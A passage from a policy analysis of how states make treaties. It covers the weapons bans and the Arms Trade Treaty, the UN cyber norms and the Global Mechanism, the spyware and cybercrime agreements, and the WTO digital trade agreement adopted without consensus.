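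Five days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions. The treaty opened for signature on 3 June. It forbids states from approving arms exports that they know would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other exports, the exporting state must itself assess the risk of serious abuses and refuse if it judges that risk to be "overriding".

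The vote came only at the end of negotiations, so the Arms Trade Treaty still contained compromises made to reach consensus. For example, its rules on ammunition are weaker than its rules on weapons, largely because the United States objected. The United States signed in 2013, never ratified, and announced in 2019 that it would not join. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020, so a state that does not vote for a treaty may still join later.

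| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Arms trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks ended without the treaty | May 1996 | November 2006 | March 2013 |
| Treaty opened for signature | December 1997 | December 2008 | June 2013 |
| Time between the two | 19 months | Just over two years | Just over two months |
| Rule for adopting the text | Two-thirds vote if consensus failed; not needed | Two-thirds vote if consensus failed; not needed | Consensus, then a General Assembly vote |
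| Parties | 162 | 112 | More than 110 |
| Major producers, users or traders outside | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Iran, Myanmar, both Koreas | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Türkiye, Iran, Ukraine | United States, Russia, India, Saudi Arabia, Israel, Türkiye, Iran |

The arms trade route looks fastest partly because the text was already finished. Counting from 2006, it took about six and a half years. The consensus rule plainly blocked the treaty in March 2013, since three states stopped a text that more than 150 supported. The states that wanted to ban mines and cluster munitions, by contrast, were a minority when they left the CCW and won most of their support afterwards.

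### Stockpiles and production

By late 2025, 94 parties to the mine treaty had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total, according to the Landmine Monitor (2025), an annual report by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Mines Action Canada (2026) reported that 42 parties to the cluster munition convention have destroyed 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. No party to that convention still has a declared stockpile to destroy.

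These totals come mainly from government declarations, and only about half of the parties to the cluster munition convention regularly file the required annual updates, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). Some of the weapons were old, and their owners would have scrapped them eventually. Finland is better evidence that membership can change what a state does. It joined the mine treaty in 2012 and had destroyed "well over one million stockpiled mines" by 2015. Finland has now left the treaty and plans to buy a million new mines for about 100 million euros, according to The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026), which cites the Finnish broadcaster Yle. Its army evidently still saw a use for mines, so it would probably have kept at least some of the old ones had the treaty not required it to destroy them.

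More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. In 2025 the Landmine Monitor listed 12 producers, all of them outside the treaty, though only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be making or developing mines. The other eight had not ruled out production. For cluster munitions, 18 countries have stopped production, and all but Argentina have joined the convention, according to UN News' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025). Another 18 still make the weapons or reserve the right to. A government that has already decided to stop production gives up little by joining, so the fact that almost all former producers have joined doesn't show that the convention made them stop.

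### Casualties

The Landmine Monitor recorded about 25 casualties a day from mines and explosive remnants of war in 1999, the year the mine treaty took effect, and about nine a day in 2013. By 2025 the figure had risen back to 19 a day. The year's total of 6,929 was 10 per cent higher than in 2024, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), published by the mine-clearance charity MAG. Common Dreams reported 165,724 recorded casualties from 1999 to 2024, an average of almost 6,400 a year. The latest years are therefore typical of the treaty's lifetime or slightly worse.

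The early decline can't all be credited to the treaty. Several wars in heavily mined countries ended around that time, including Angola's in 2002, and clearance teams had been working since before 1997. The later rise is not good evidence that the treaty failed. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined, accounted for half of the casualties in 2025. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Syria's total rose by more than 50 per cent as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government.

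Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused only about a quarter of the casualties from mines and unexploded munitions in 2024. Improvised mines, which armed groups often build themselves, caused a third. Most of the rest came from anti-vehicle mines and unexploded munitions, which the mine treaty does not ban. Destroying government stockpiles does little to prevent casualties from these other weapons. But casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines, the treaty's main target, tripled between 2020 and 2024 to their highest level since 2011.

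Clearance is a more direct effect, because the treaty gives each party a deadline to clear its land. In 2024 parties released 1,115 square kilometres to civilian use, but surveyors had judged 80 per cent of it safe from records and interviews, without any physical search. This is still useful to a farmer who had been avoiding the field. Only five parties completed clearance between 2014 and 2025.

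Membership of the convention is a better guide to who uses cluster munitions. These weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. Attacks caused 946 of the casualties, all in Ukraine and Myanmar, which are outside the convention. Nobody has confirmed that any state used cluster munitions after joining, though an unidentified force used them in May 2026 in Mali, which is a party. This record also reflects who chose to join, since the states that expected to need the weapons mostly stayed out.

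### Restraint by states outside the treaties

Supporters of these treaties argue that the stigma also affects governments that never joined, as Adam Bower does for mines in *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017). The United States is the main example. According to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), until 2024 it sent no banned mines abroad, made no new ones, and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also spent more than any other country on clearing mines.

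Some of that restraint began before the treaty. The American moratorium on exports dates from 1992, five years before the signing in Ottawa. The campaign against mines encouraged the moratorium and also produced the treaty. The treaty may have helped the moratorium survive for 32 years, but it is hard to say how much, because we don't know what the United States would have done without it.

The restraint was also easy to reverse, because the United States had not joined the treaty and so did not have to withdraw from it. In late 2024 President Biden approved two transfers of mines to Ukraine. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that removes geographical limits and lets commanders decide where to use self-deactivating mines, which the treaty also bans.

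Cluster munitions followed a similar course. The American company Textron said in 2016 that it would stop making its cluster weapon, the last in production in the United States. It cited weak orders and the difficulty of getting foreign sales approved, at a time when Saudi Arabia was being criticized for using the weapon in Yemen. The stigma against cluster munitions probably contributed, but so did the war in Yemen. Israel's last known manufacturer had also stopped by 2020, but in September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States.

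UN votes are a weak measure of the cluster munition convention's influence on states that haven't joined it, because voting for a resolution doesn't oblige a government to give up any weapons. In December 2025, 138 states supported the General Assembly's annual resolution in favour of the convention, including 25 that have not joined it. Only Russia and the United States voted against it, the United States for the first time.

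Member states' territory and companies can also be involved in the trade. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress about a plan to send almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine through private firms, some of them Bulgarian. Bulgaria is a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which forbids members to transfer these weapons or help others do so.

The Arms Trade Treaty's effect is the hardest to isolate. European Union members had agreed on similar criteria for arms exports before the treaty existed, so many of its European parties could join without changing much. The United States and Russia, which together supplied about half of the world's major arms exports in 2020–24, are not bound by it. SIPRI reports that membership is growing slowly, that important suppliers and recipients remain outside, and that many parties fail to report. In 2025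 the treaty's meetings at least gave states a place to argue over arms transfers to Israel and to the forces fighting in Sudan.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munition convention on 6 March 2025. Its parliament had approved the withdrawal in July 2024 by 103 votes to one, with four abstentions, according to Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions*. The defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, said, "Such conventions are significant when all countries adhere to them."

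Five states then left the mine treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months after notice. All five governments cited the threat from Russia. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said that Finland faced no immediate military threat but had a long border with a country outside the treaty (*Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb*).

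| State | Left the mine treaty | Reported plans |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia | December 2025 | Not among the states planning new production in early 2026 |
| Lithuania | December 2025 | New production |
| Finland | January 2026 | A million mines by 2028, made in Finland |
| Poland | February 2026 | New production; able to mine its borders within 48 hours |

Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk set the 48-hour target, according to the Counter-IED Report. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that the Finnish and Polish plans together involve millions of mines.

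Every EU member that borders Russia has now left the mine treaty. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed, so geography alone did not decide the matter. The withdrawals still fit the problem described earlier, that a state outside a weapons agreement gains an advantage over those inside it. The treaty still has 162 parties, including Lebanon, which joined recently, but most of them do not expect a land war with a neighbour that uses mines.

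Ukraine is in a worse legal position. A party that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends, so Ukraine could not leave by the normal route. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The other parties replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension. The Landmine Monitor has since found that Ukraine has been using anti-personnel mines. The restriction on wartime withdrawal was meant to stop governments from leaving when they were most tempted to use mines, but it also gives any government that fears a war a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

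The treaty has no penalties for leaving, so the parties had few ways to respond. At their December 2025 meeting they expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals, wording that New Zealand, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama considered too weak. Harsher language, however, might have made it more awkward for the five to return.

Most users of either weapon are states that never joined the treaty banning it. The Landmine Monitor's 2026 report found new use of anti-personnel mines by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran and Thailand used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a party to the mine ban treaty, of laying mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denied.

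### Applying the precedent to software-based weapons

A similar process on autonomous weapons would begin with more support than either earlier one, judging by the 98 states that campaigners counted as open to negotiations. But the weapons would be harder to regulate. The mine treaty covers any mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". An expert can usually tell from the fuse whether a mine fits that definition, and the fuse will work the same way in twenty years, whereas a software update can change how a drone works.

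Campaigners reply that the mine treaty already regulates what a weapon does and who controls it. It bans an explosive charge set off by its victim but allows the same charge if a soldier detonates it by remote control. The International Committee of the Red Cross has described mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The cluster munition convention goes further, because a submunition's ability to detect and attack a single target is one of the tests for exemption. Negotiators have therefore written rules about sensors and human control before, which largely answers the objection that autonomous weapons cannot be defined.

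Dropping the consensus requirement doesn't solve the problem of proving violations. A tripwire shows how a mine worked, and unexploded submunitions can show where a weapon was made. Remains found in Ukraine in 2025 revealed that Russia had used North Korean cluster munitions. The wreck of a drone might identify its maker, but it wouldn't show whether a person or a program chose the target. Software is also harder to count than mines, because a state can destroy a million mines in front of witnesses, but nobody can be sure that it has deleted every copy of a program.

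Supporters of a treaty can answer that most members of both bans seem to have complied, although neither ban has inspectors who routinely check. Even the five governments that wanted mines back gave notice and waited six months, when they could have built up stocks in secret. This is a fair point about states with open politics and an active press. But Greece still holds mines it should have destroyed by 2008, and Ukraine's conduct suggests that a government fighting for survival may use a banned weapon despite having signed the ban.

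The military value of autonomous weapons is probably a bigger obstacle to a treaty than verification. By 1997 many Western governments thought they could defend themselves without anti-personnel mines. Few would say the same today about drones that keep working when jamming cuts their link to the pilot. The treaty campaigners want would partly address this by banning only some autonomous weapons, such as those that target people, and regulating the rest, so a country on Russia's border could still keep drones that find and attack tanks.

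The Arms Trade Treaty offers another route, but its supporters had a complete treaty text when they turned to the General Assembly in 2013. No such text exists for autonomous weapons, so the Assembly would have to start its own negotiations, which it could do by vote, as it did for the nuclear ban.

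## Voluntary norms for cyber operations and a permanent UN forum

Since 1998 governments have also argued at the United Nations about states using software to break into each other's computers. They have not written a treaty on these operations, but they have agreed by consensus on eleven voluntary norms and, in July 2025, on a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism. They reached these agreements while most other consensus bodies dealing with security were deadlocked.

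### Expert groups, rival tracks and the Global Mechanism

Russia first raised the subject at the UN, in a draft resolution. From 2004 the UN convened six successive Groups of Governmental Experts. Each had 15 to 25 members, met in private and could report only if every member agreed. The first group ended in 2005 without a report. The third agreed in 2013 that international law, in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of computers.

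The fourth group wrote the eleven norms in 2015. Under these norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure such as power grids, attack other countries' computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber operations. Other norms cover helping a state under attack, reporting software flaws and respecting human rights online.

In June 2017 the fifth group ended without a report. The United States wanted the group to explain how the law on self-defence, countermeasures and armed conflict applies to cyber operations. Cuba's expert objected that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war and excuse the use of force by individual states. Russia and China reportedly held similar views.

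The following year both sides put the dispute to a vote in the General Assembly. Russia's proposal for a working group open to all UN members passed by 119 votes to 46, and a US proposal for another small expert group passed by 138 to 12. Many governments voted for both, so two bodies began discussing nearly the same subject. Voting got around the veto but fragmented the discussions. This did less damage than it might have, since both groups reported by consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the norms.

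A second working group of all UN members finished in July 2025 with the agreement on the Global Mechanism. France and Russia had each proposed their own design for a permanent forum, and Bean notes in *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* that the new body's very long official title combines the two proposals. The working group's report also endorsed a directory of government contacts for use in a crisis and eight voluntary measures to build confidence between states.

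The Mechanism works in five-year cycles, with a review conference in the fifth year. Each year it holds a plenary and a separate week of meetings for two thematic groups, one on specific threats and one on helping poorer states build their defences. The plenary takes every decision by consensus, as Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026) explains. It otherwise follows the General Assembly's rules of procedure, which allow voting.

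Procedural disputes began at the organisational session in March 2026, when Russia questioned how the UN secretariat had handled the nomination of the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador. Iran and Russia then objected to the wording of one agenda item, and the session ended without an agenda. A larger group, including China, Belarus and Cuba, insisted that states approve the leaders of the thematic groups by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*.

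By the first substantive session, from 20 to 24 July, López had found a way around both problems. She negotiated an agenda covering 2026 and 2027, which the plenary adopted on the first morning without objection. She appointed the four group leaders, from Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands, under the chair's customary powers, so there was no decision for a state to block. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* records that Nicaragua and Venezuela complained, but the four kept their posts.

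### Why these talks produced agreements

States can accept the norms easily because they are not legally binding. A government that dislikes a norm can join the consensus and later ignore it, as Russia did with the voluntary framework on ammunition. The norms also don't require any state to give up a capability, so states have little reason to worry about which capabilities their rivals keep.

Vague wording also helped. The norm on infrastructure covers only activity that is contrary to a state's obligations under international law, and states disagree about what those obligations are, so a government that considers its operation lawful can claim to respect the norm. The 2025 agreement can also be read in two ways. Western governments present the Mechanism as a place to put existing norms into practice. NAIIS's *Substantive Work of the UN Global Mechanism Has Commenced* (2026), from a Russian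 information-security association, describes the Mechanism's most important function as progress towards new binding obligations.

EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* adds a third explanation, that states agreed on a text because each working group was about to expire. Deadlines probably helped, but the expert groups of 2005 and 2017 also had deadlines and were writing voluntary texts, and neither reached agreement. Unlike the other groups, the 2017 group tried to say exactly how international law applies, which would have removed the ambiguity that made earlier agreement possible.

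Russia also had a reason to settle in 2025 that may have mattered as much as the deadline. In 2022 and 2023 the General Assembly had voted by wide margins for a French-led plan for a permanent forum. If the working group had failed, the plan's supporters could probably have set up that forum through another General Assembly vote, without Russia's consent. The forum Russia agreed to gives it a veto but, as its opponents wanted, has no instruction to negotiate a treaty.

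The Mechanism has no such deadline. Its review conference can change how it works but does not decide whether it continues, so a state that blocks a text no longer risks losing the forum. EU Cyber Direct hopes that regular reviews of what states have implemented will replace some of the pressure a deadline created, but a review four years away seems a weak substitute for a mandate that expires within days.

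### What the texts leave open

States still disagree about how international law applies to cyber operations, including when an operation counts as an armed attack that justifies self-defence and what a victim may do in response to a less serious one. Canada's representative pointed to these gaps when the working group closed in 2025. More governments, including South Korea and Thailand, now publish their legal positions, which makes the disagreements easier to see.

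Governments also disagree about whether to write a treaty. Russia has wanted one for years and pressed again for binding agreements at the July session. The United States and most European governments refuse. The consensus rule works against Russia here, because any of these governments can stop the Mechanism from starting negotiations. But the disagreement would probably block a treaty under any rule, because, according to Bean, its supporters are a small coalition.

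Funding is another gap. The 2025 report mentions a voluntary fund to help poorer states but gives few details, and the United States questioned its usefulness. Many developing countries asked for the fund in March. Some donors prefer to run their own projects, and the EU has committed €140 million to such projects, according to the EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026).

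No UN body judges whether a state has broken a norm. Each government decides whom to blame for an attack and how much evidence to publish.

### Objections to outside experts

Private companies own and run most of the networks that states are discussing, so the Mechanism lets outside organisations apply to attend its plenaries. Under rules published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, any state can veto an applicant without giving a reason. The chair may consult the objecting state for up to three months and can then propose admitting the organisation, but only if there is consensus to do so, which means the objecting state can block any attempt to override its veto.

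In 2026, 92 organisations applied for accreditation, and objections kept out 50 of them (54 per cent). *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that Russia alone objected to 43. Hakmeh's and Kaspar's own organisations were among those excluded, as were the EU Institute for Security Studies and a research centre at the University of Łódź in Poland. CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns* reported that objections had kept 32 of 86 applicants (37 per cent), including Microsoft, out of the working group that ended in 2025.

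López consulted the eight objecting states before the July session, and none changed its position. A machine transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), records the debate that followed. Russia replied to its critics that it was using a right under a procedure all members had agreed to. It said the organisations it had rejected made unfounded accusations about cyberattacks or spread propaganda. Nicaragua and Cuba also defended the agreed rules. China said the question was whether outside groups should respect those rules, and that it supported their participation in principle.

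Russia is right on the legal point. Even Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), which more than 30 organisations and experts signed, accepts that states may object. Chile and Canada tried and failed to get more open rules in 2025. They and the other governments that now complain accepted the veto over participants as part of a package that included the forum.

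The critics have a better argument, which is that the same paragraph encourages states to use objections "judiciously, bearing in mind the spirit of inclusivity". Rejecting nearly half of all applicants is hard to reconcile with that. But the paragraph sets no limit on the number of objections. This ambiguity helped states agree in 2025, and it now makes the objections hard to challenge.

EU governments used the veto once, against the Russian company Positive Technologies. Estonia said the company had supported Russia's security service, the FSB, and was under EU sanctions. Unlike Russia, the EU published its reasons. Russia still complained about the exclusion and asked for an explanation.

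The practical loss is limited. Accredited organisations can attend plenaries and speak in dedicated sessions but have no part in decisions, and those without accreditation can still send written comments. Small states may lose the most. Kiribati told the meeting that it had few experts of its own and that outside partners had helped it write its cyber security strategy, whereas the United States can consult Microsoft at any time.

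States have not agreed whether the veto also covers the thematic groups, which hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December 2026. Canada, Britain and Switzerland say the groups are informal, so anyone may take part. Iran wants only accredited organisations to brief them. China warns that if the groups follow looser rules, states will not trust their conclusions enough to adopt them. The practice established in December will be hard to change before the review conference.

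### Whether the norms restrain states

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and over NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017. The White House estimated NotPetya's worldwide damage at about $10 billion. Russia denied involvement. If the American account is correct, Russia broke the norm on infrastructure that it had helped write.

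More recent reports suggest little improvement. In June 2026 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributed three-quarters of cyberattacks on the country's critical infrastructure to states (Poireault, 2026, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns*). In July the EU accused the FSB of infiltrating government networks and sabotaging infrastructure. States also break into critical infrastructure networks to spy, which the norms do not forbid, so the British figure is not a count of violations.

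Some operations fall between spying and sabotage. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had gained access to energy, water and transport networks so they could disrupt them in a future crisis. China denied this. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States was placing software in Russia's power grid for a similar purpose. A government can argue that such preparation breaks no norm as long as the networks keep working.

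The best evidence that a cyber norm changed behaviour comes from a promise outside the UN list. In September 2015 the presidents of China and the United States agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye, examined 262 break-ins by groups the company believed to be Chinese and found a sharp decline. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye also pointed to military reform in China and to American indictments and threats of sanctions as likely causes.

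Norms give victims a standard to cite. After a cyberattack shut down Albanian government services in 2022, Albania blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations. The White House said Iran had disregarded the norm against damaging infrastructure that serves the public. Iran denied responsibility, as governments accused of sabotage usually do. They may fear condemnation, which would be a small effect of the norm, but they would have good reason to hide such operations even without the norm.

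All of this evidence comes from attacks that became public. It shows that the norms have not stopped states from attacking infrastructure. Researchers cannot tell whether there would have been more attacks without the norms, because they have no record of attacks that governments considered and rejected.

### Coalitions and treaties outside the security talks

Governments have dealt with narrower parts of the problem elsewhere, mostly crime and the trade in hacking tools.

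| Arrangement | Members | Commitments | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, 2001 | About 80 states | Binding: make hacking and related acts crimes, preserve digital evidence, help foreign police | About two-thirds of UN members had similar criminal laws by 2023, up from just over a third in 2013 |
| Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, 2018 | About 80 states and over 1,000 companies and other organisations | Nine voluntary principles | No system for checking compliance |
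| Counter Ransomware Initiative, 2021 | 68 members in late 2024 | Share information, disrupt payments and help members under attack | Ransom payments fell by about a third in 2024, for several reasons |
| Pall Mall code for states, 2025 | 27 states | Voluntary rules on buying, exporting and using hacking tools | No common reporting |
| Pall Mall guidelines for industry, 2026 | 14 governments | Voluntary standards for companies that make, sell or finance the tools | Too recent to judge |
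| UN Cybercrime Convention, 2024 | 72 signatories in October 2025 | Binding once in force: similar crimes, wider sharing of evidence | Not yet in force |

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in London on 6 February 2024 with other governments, companies, academics and campaigners, according to *The Pall Mall Process* (2025). It concerns commercial spyware and other tools that let a buyer break into phones and computers. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) builds on the UN norms, including the one against the spread of malicious tools. Its supporters say they will consider human rights when they license exports, and Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (2026) offers guidance on this. But 17 of the code's 47 practices commit a government only to "exploring" opportunities to act.

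The guidelines for companies followed on 11 November 2026. Under them, sellers should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that representatives of 43 countries attended the conference, but only 14 governments endorsed the text, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan. The guidelines carry no penalties, but governments can still put pressure on a company by refusing to buy from it or license its exports, so the guidelines could have some force in countries that host or supply the industry.

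Starks (2026) reports in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* that campaigners took part in the drafting but did not get mandatory switches for disabling misused tools. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, told Starks that countries were acting on the code at home but nobody had a clear way to track their progress. Some participants had earlier accused Britain and France of restricting other countries' access to these tools while promoting their own producers.

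The spyware market reaches far beyond the coalition. In October 2026 Apple warned iPhone users in 99 countries that they might be targets of mercenary spyware (Starks, 2026, *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections*). A warning does not confirm an infection, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Issues iPhone Spyware Warnings in 99 Countries* (2026). The warnings also show where the targets were but not who bought or sold the software, so they can't measure leakage. Amirfar (2026) argues in *Tackling Spyware Abuse* for binding, enforceable rules. These would give victims more than a voluntary code does, but a government that sells or uses spyware freely could stay out of a treaty too.

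The Counter Ransomware Initiative targets criminals who lock an organisation's data and demand payment. The United States launched it in 2021 with about 30 partners, without inviting Russia, where many of the gangs are thought to operate. In 2023 most members declared that their central governments should not pay ransoms. The company Chainalysis estimated that worldwide payments fell from a record $1.25 billion in 2023, the initiative's second full year, to about $814 million in 2024. Better backups and police operations against two large gangs probably explain much of the fall. At the UN session in July 2026, several governments still called ransomware the most acute threat.

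France launched the Paris Call in 2018, a year after the UN experts had failed to agree, and opened it to companies as well as governments. The United States joined in 2021, while Russia and China stayed out. Its principles go beyond the UN norms in some areas, such as protecting elections and the internet's core infrastructure, but signatories that ignore them face no consequences.

There are two cybercrime treaties because Russia never accepted the first, the Budapest Convention. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation to which Russia then belonged, wrote the convention, and Russia could not veto it. Russia objected to a provision that lets police obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government, if whoever may lawfully disclose the data consents. A state that is outside the Council of Europe and did not help write the convention can join only by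 invitation, and any existing party can veto the invitation.

In December 2019 Russia won a General Assembly vote, by 79 to 60 with 33 abstentions, to begin work on a UN cybercrime treaty. The United States and the EU voted against it but took part in the negotiations, whose rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. That rule helped them in August 2024, when Iran tried to delete a clause barring states from using the treaty to suppress human rights and lost by 102 votes to 23. Under a consensus rule, Iran could have held up the whole text. The negotiators adopted the treaty without a vote, and the Assembly did the same that December.

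Russia, China, the EU and Britain were among those that signed the UN cybercrime convention in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Human rights groups and technology companies fear that governments will use it to pursue critics abroad, because it covers the sharing of digital evidence on any crime punishable by at least four years in prison, including crimes that involve no hacking. A state may refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for political opinions, but the decision rests with the government that receives the request.

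## The digital trade agreement among 66 members of the World Trade Organization

The states that wrote the Budapest Convention could go ahead without Russia because they did not need the UN to accept their treaty. Inside the WTO, however, any of the 166 members can stop a coalition's agreement from becoming part of WTO law, even if the agreement would not bind that member. By March 2026 members had blocked two agreements this way, one on digital trade and one on investment. At a conference that month in Yaoundé, Cameroon, they also let a 28-year-old ban on digital customs duties lapse.

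### Annex 4 and the tariff schedules

Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty lists the plurilateral agreements that count as WTO law, such as the one that opens government purchasing to foreign bidders. A listed agreement binds only the members that accept it and creates no rights or duties for the others. But under Article X:9, members "may decide exclusively by consensus to add that agreement to Annex 4" (quoted in Kanth, 2026, *WTO*). The treaty allows votes on some other decisions when consensus fails. For example, three-quarters of the members can impose an interpretation of the trade rules on the rest. The word "exclusively" rules out a vote on additions to Annex 4, so one member can block an agreement that would apply only to the other 165.

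Members that stay out of an agreement still have some reason to care whether it is listed, because WTO staff, paid from the common budget, would then service it, and it could become the starting point for later rules on the subject. Coalitions want a listing partly for the same reasons and partly because they could then enforce the agreement through the WTO's dispute system.

The Information Technology Agreement of 1996 avoided Annex 4. Every WTO member has a tariff schedule, a legally binding list of the highest duties it may charge on each product, and other members have little reason to stop it from promising lower ones. The 29 governments that began the agreement wrote zero duties on computers, chips and telecommunications equipment into their own schedules. WTO rules generally require a member to charge all the others the same tariff, so outsiders benefited too. The founders therefore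 waited to put the agreement into effect until its participants accounted for a critical mass of trade in these products, which happened in early 1997.

This method suits few subjects, because the schedules contain only tariffs and promises about access to markets for services. One later coalition used its members' services schedules to adopt rules on licensing foreign service providers, but India and South Africa objected to the changed schedules and held them up until February 2024. Kelsey's *The backdoor strategy to adopt plurilateral agreements in the WTO* reports that most participants signed a side letter stating that the move would set no precedent. A rule on spam or electronic signatures has no obvious place in either kind of schedule, so the coalition on digital trade needed Annex 4.

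### The talks from 2017 to 2024

At a ministerial conference in Buenos Aires in December 2017, groups of members announced that they would work on several subjects, including electronic commerce, that the full membership had not agreed to negotiate. Australia, Japan and Singapore led the formal talks on electronic commerce, which began in 2019 and were open to any member. The talks ended on 26 July 2024 with 91 members taking part. Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, assessed the text in *Important but modest success as WTO e-commerce negotiations are finalised*.

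The agreement was modest mainly because negotiators had dropped the hardest subjects. It has no rules guaranteeing that companies can move data freely across borders, limiting laws that make them store data locally, or stopping governments from demanding their source code. The United States had promoted all three kinds of rules for years, but withdrew its support in October 2023 because it wanted room to regulate its own technology companies. China, which restricts transfers of data abroad, was unlikely to accept strong rules on data transfers or local storage.

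A coalition can ignore objectors outside it but still needs a text that its own largest members will accept. Although this coalition dropped the difficult subjects, the United States was not among the 82 of 91 participants that backed the text. The University of Adelaide's *The New Agreement on Electronic Commerce updates The World Trade Organisation Rulebook* (2024) named the United States and Indonesia among the participants that had not signed on, and cited elections and continuing consultations as the reasons.

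The convenors, Australia, Japan and Singapore, summarised the agreement's obligations in a factsheet attached to their joint release, DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026). Parties must treat electronic contracts and invoices as legally valid, apart from exceptions in their laws. They must have laws that protect personal data and online consumers, and must let people opt out of unwanted marketing messages. They may not charge customs duties on electronic transmissions between one another, though they can review that article after five years.

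Much of the rest of the agreement only encourages governments to act, for example by accepting all customs documents through a single website or recognising each other's electronic signatures. Even the binding parts leave governments much choice. Parties must have a law on personal data, but the agreement sets no common level of protection, so a country with a weak law could probably comply.

Like the electronic customs forms discussed earlier, these rules mostly help a country whether or not others adopt them, so the agreement can work without the countries that object to it. The convenors cite an estimate by the WTO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that the agreement could add $8.7 trillion to world GDP by 2040. That figure assumes every WTO member applies the agreement, but most have not joined. The British trade minister, Bryant (2026), gave a smaller projection of up to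 0.43 per cent of the participants' GDP.

### Going ahead without a listing

India and South Africa had set out their legal objection in a joint paper in early 2021. They accepted that members may make agreements among themselves, but argued that nobody could bring new rules into the WTO without a mandate from all members at the start and consensus at the end. On that view, letting anyone join the talks did not make them legitimate.

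The coalition asked the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, to list the agreement, but failed to get consensus in both February and December 2025. Kelsey reports that an early draft agenda for Yaoundé included another attempt, but later drafts left it out.

On 28 March 2026, during the conference, 66 members accounting for about 70 per cent of world trade announced that they would apply the agreement among themselves while still seeking a listing. Once 45 members have ratified the agreement, it will take effect for those members. The threshold is a number of governments, not a share of trade, so the agreement could start without China or any other particular large economy. The Information Technology Agreement could not have worked that way, because its members were giving tariff cuts to outsiders.

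Ungphakorn, in *What is behind the e-commerce standoff at the WTO*, had warned that taking the text outside the WTO would significantly weaken its effect. Enforcement is one weakness. If the loser of a WTO dispute doesn't comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, for instance by raising tariffs on unrelated goods. The 66 members replaced the WTO's dispute body with their own committee and arranged for arbitrators to hear appeals. But Kelsey points out that these arrangements do not settle how a winner could suspend concessions it owes under other WTO agreements. A winner that raised tariffs without the right to do so might itself be breaking WTO rules.

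The participants also depend on the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, who agreed to their request to act as depositary, the official who receives and records ratifications. India and Pakistan challenged this at the General Council in July. Pakistan said it had no problem with the agreement's content, only with using WTO staff and institutions for something that members had not approved. India also asked about the one million Swiss francs budgeted for servicing the agreement, according to Kanth.

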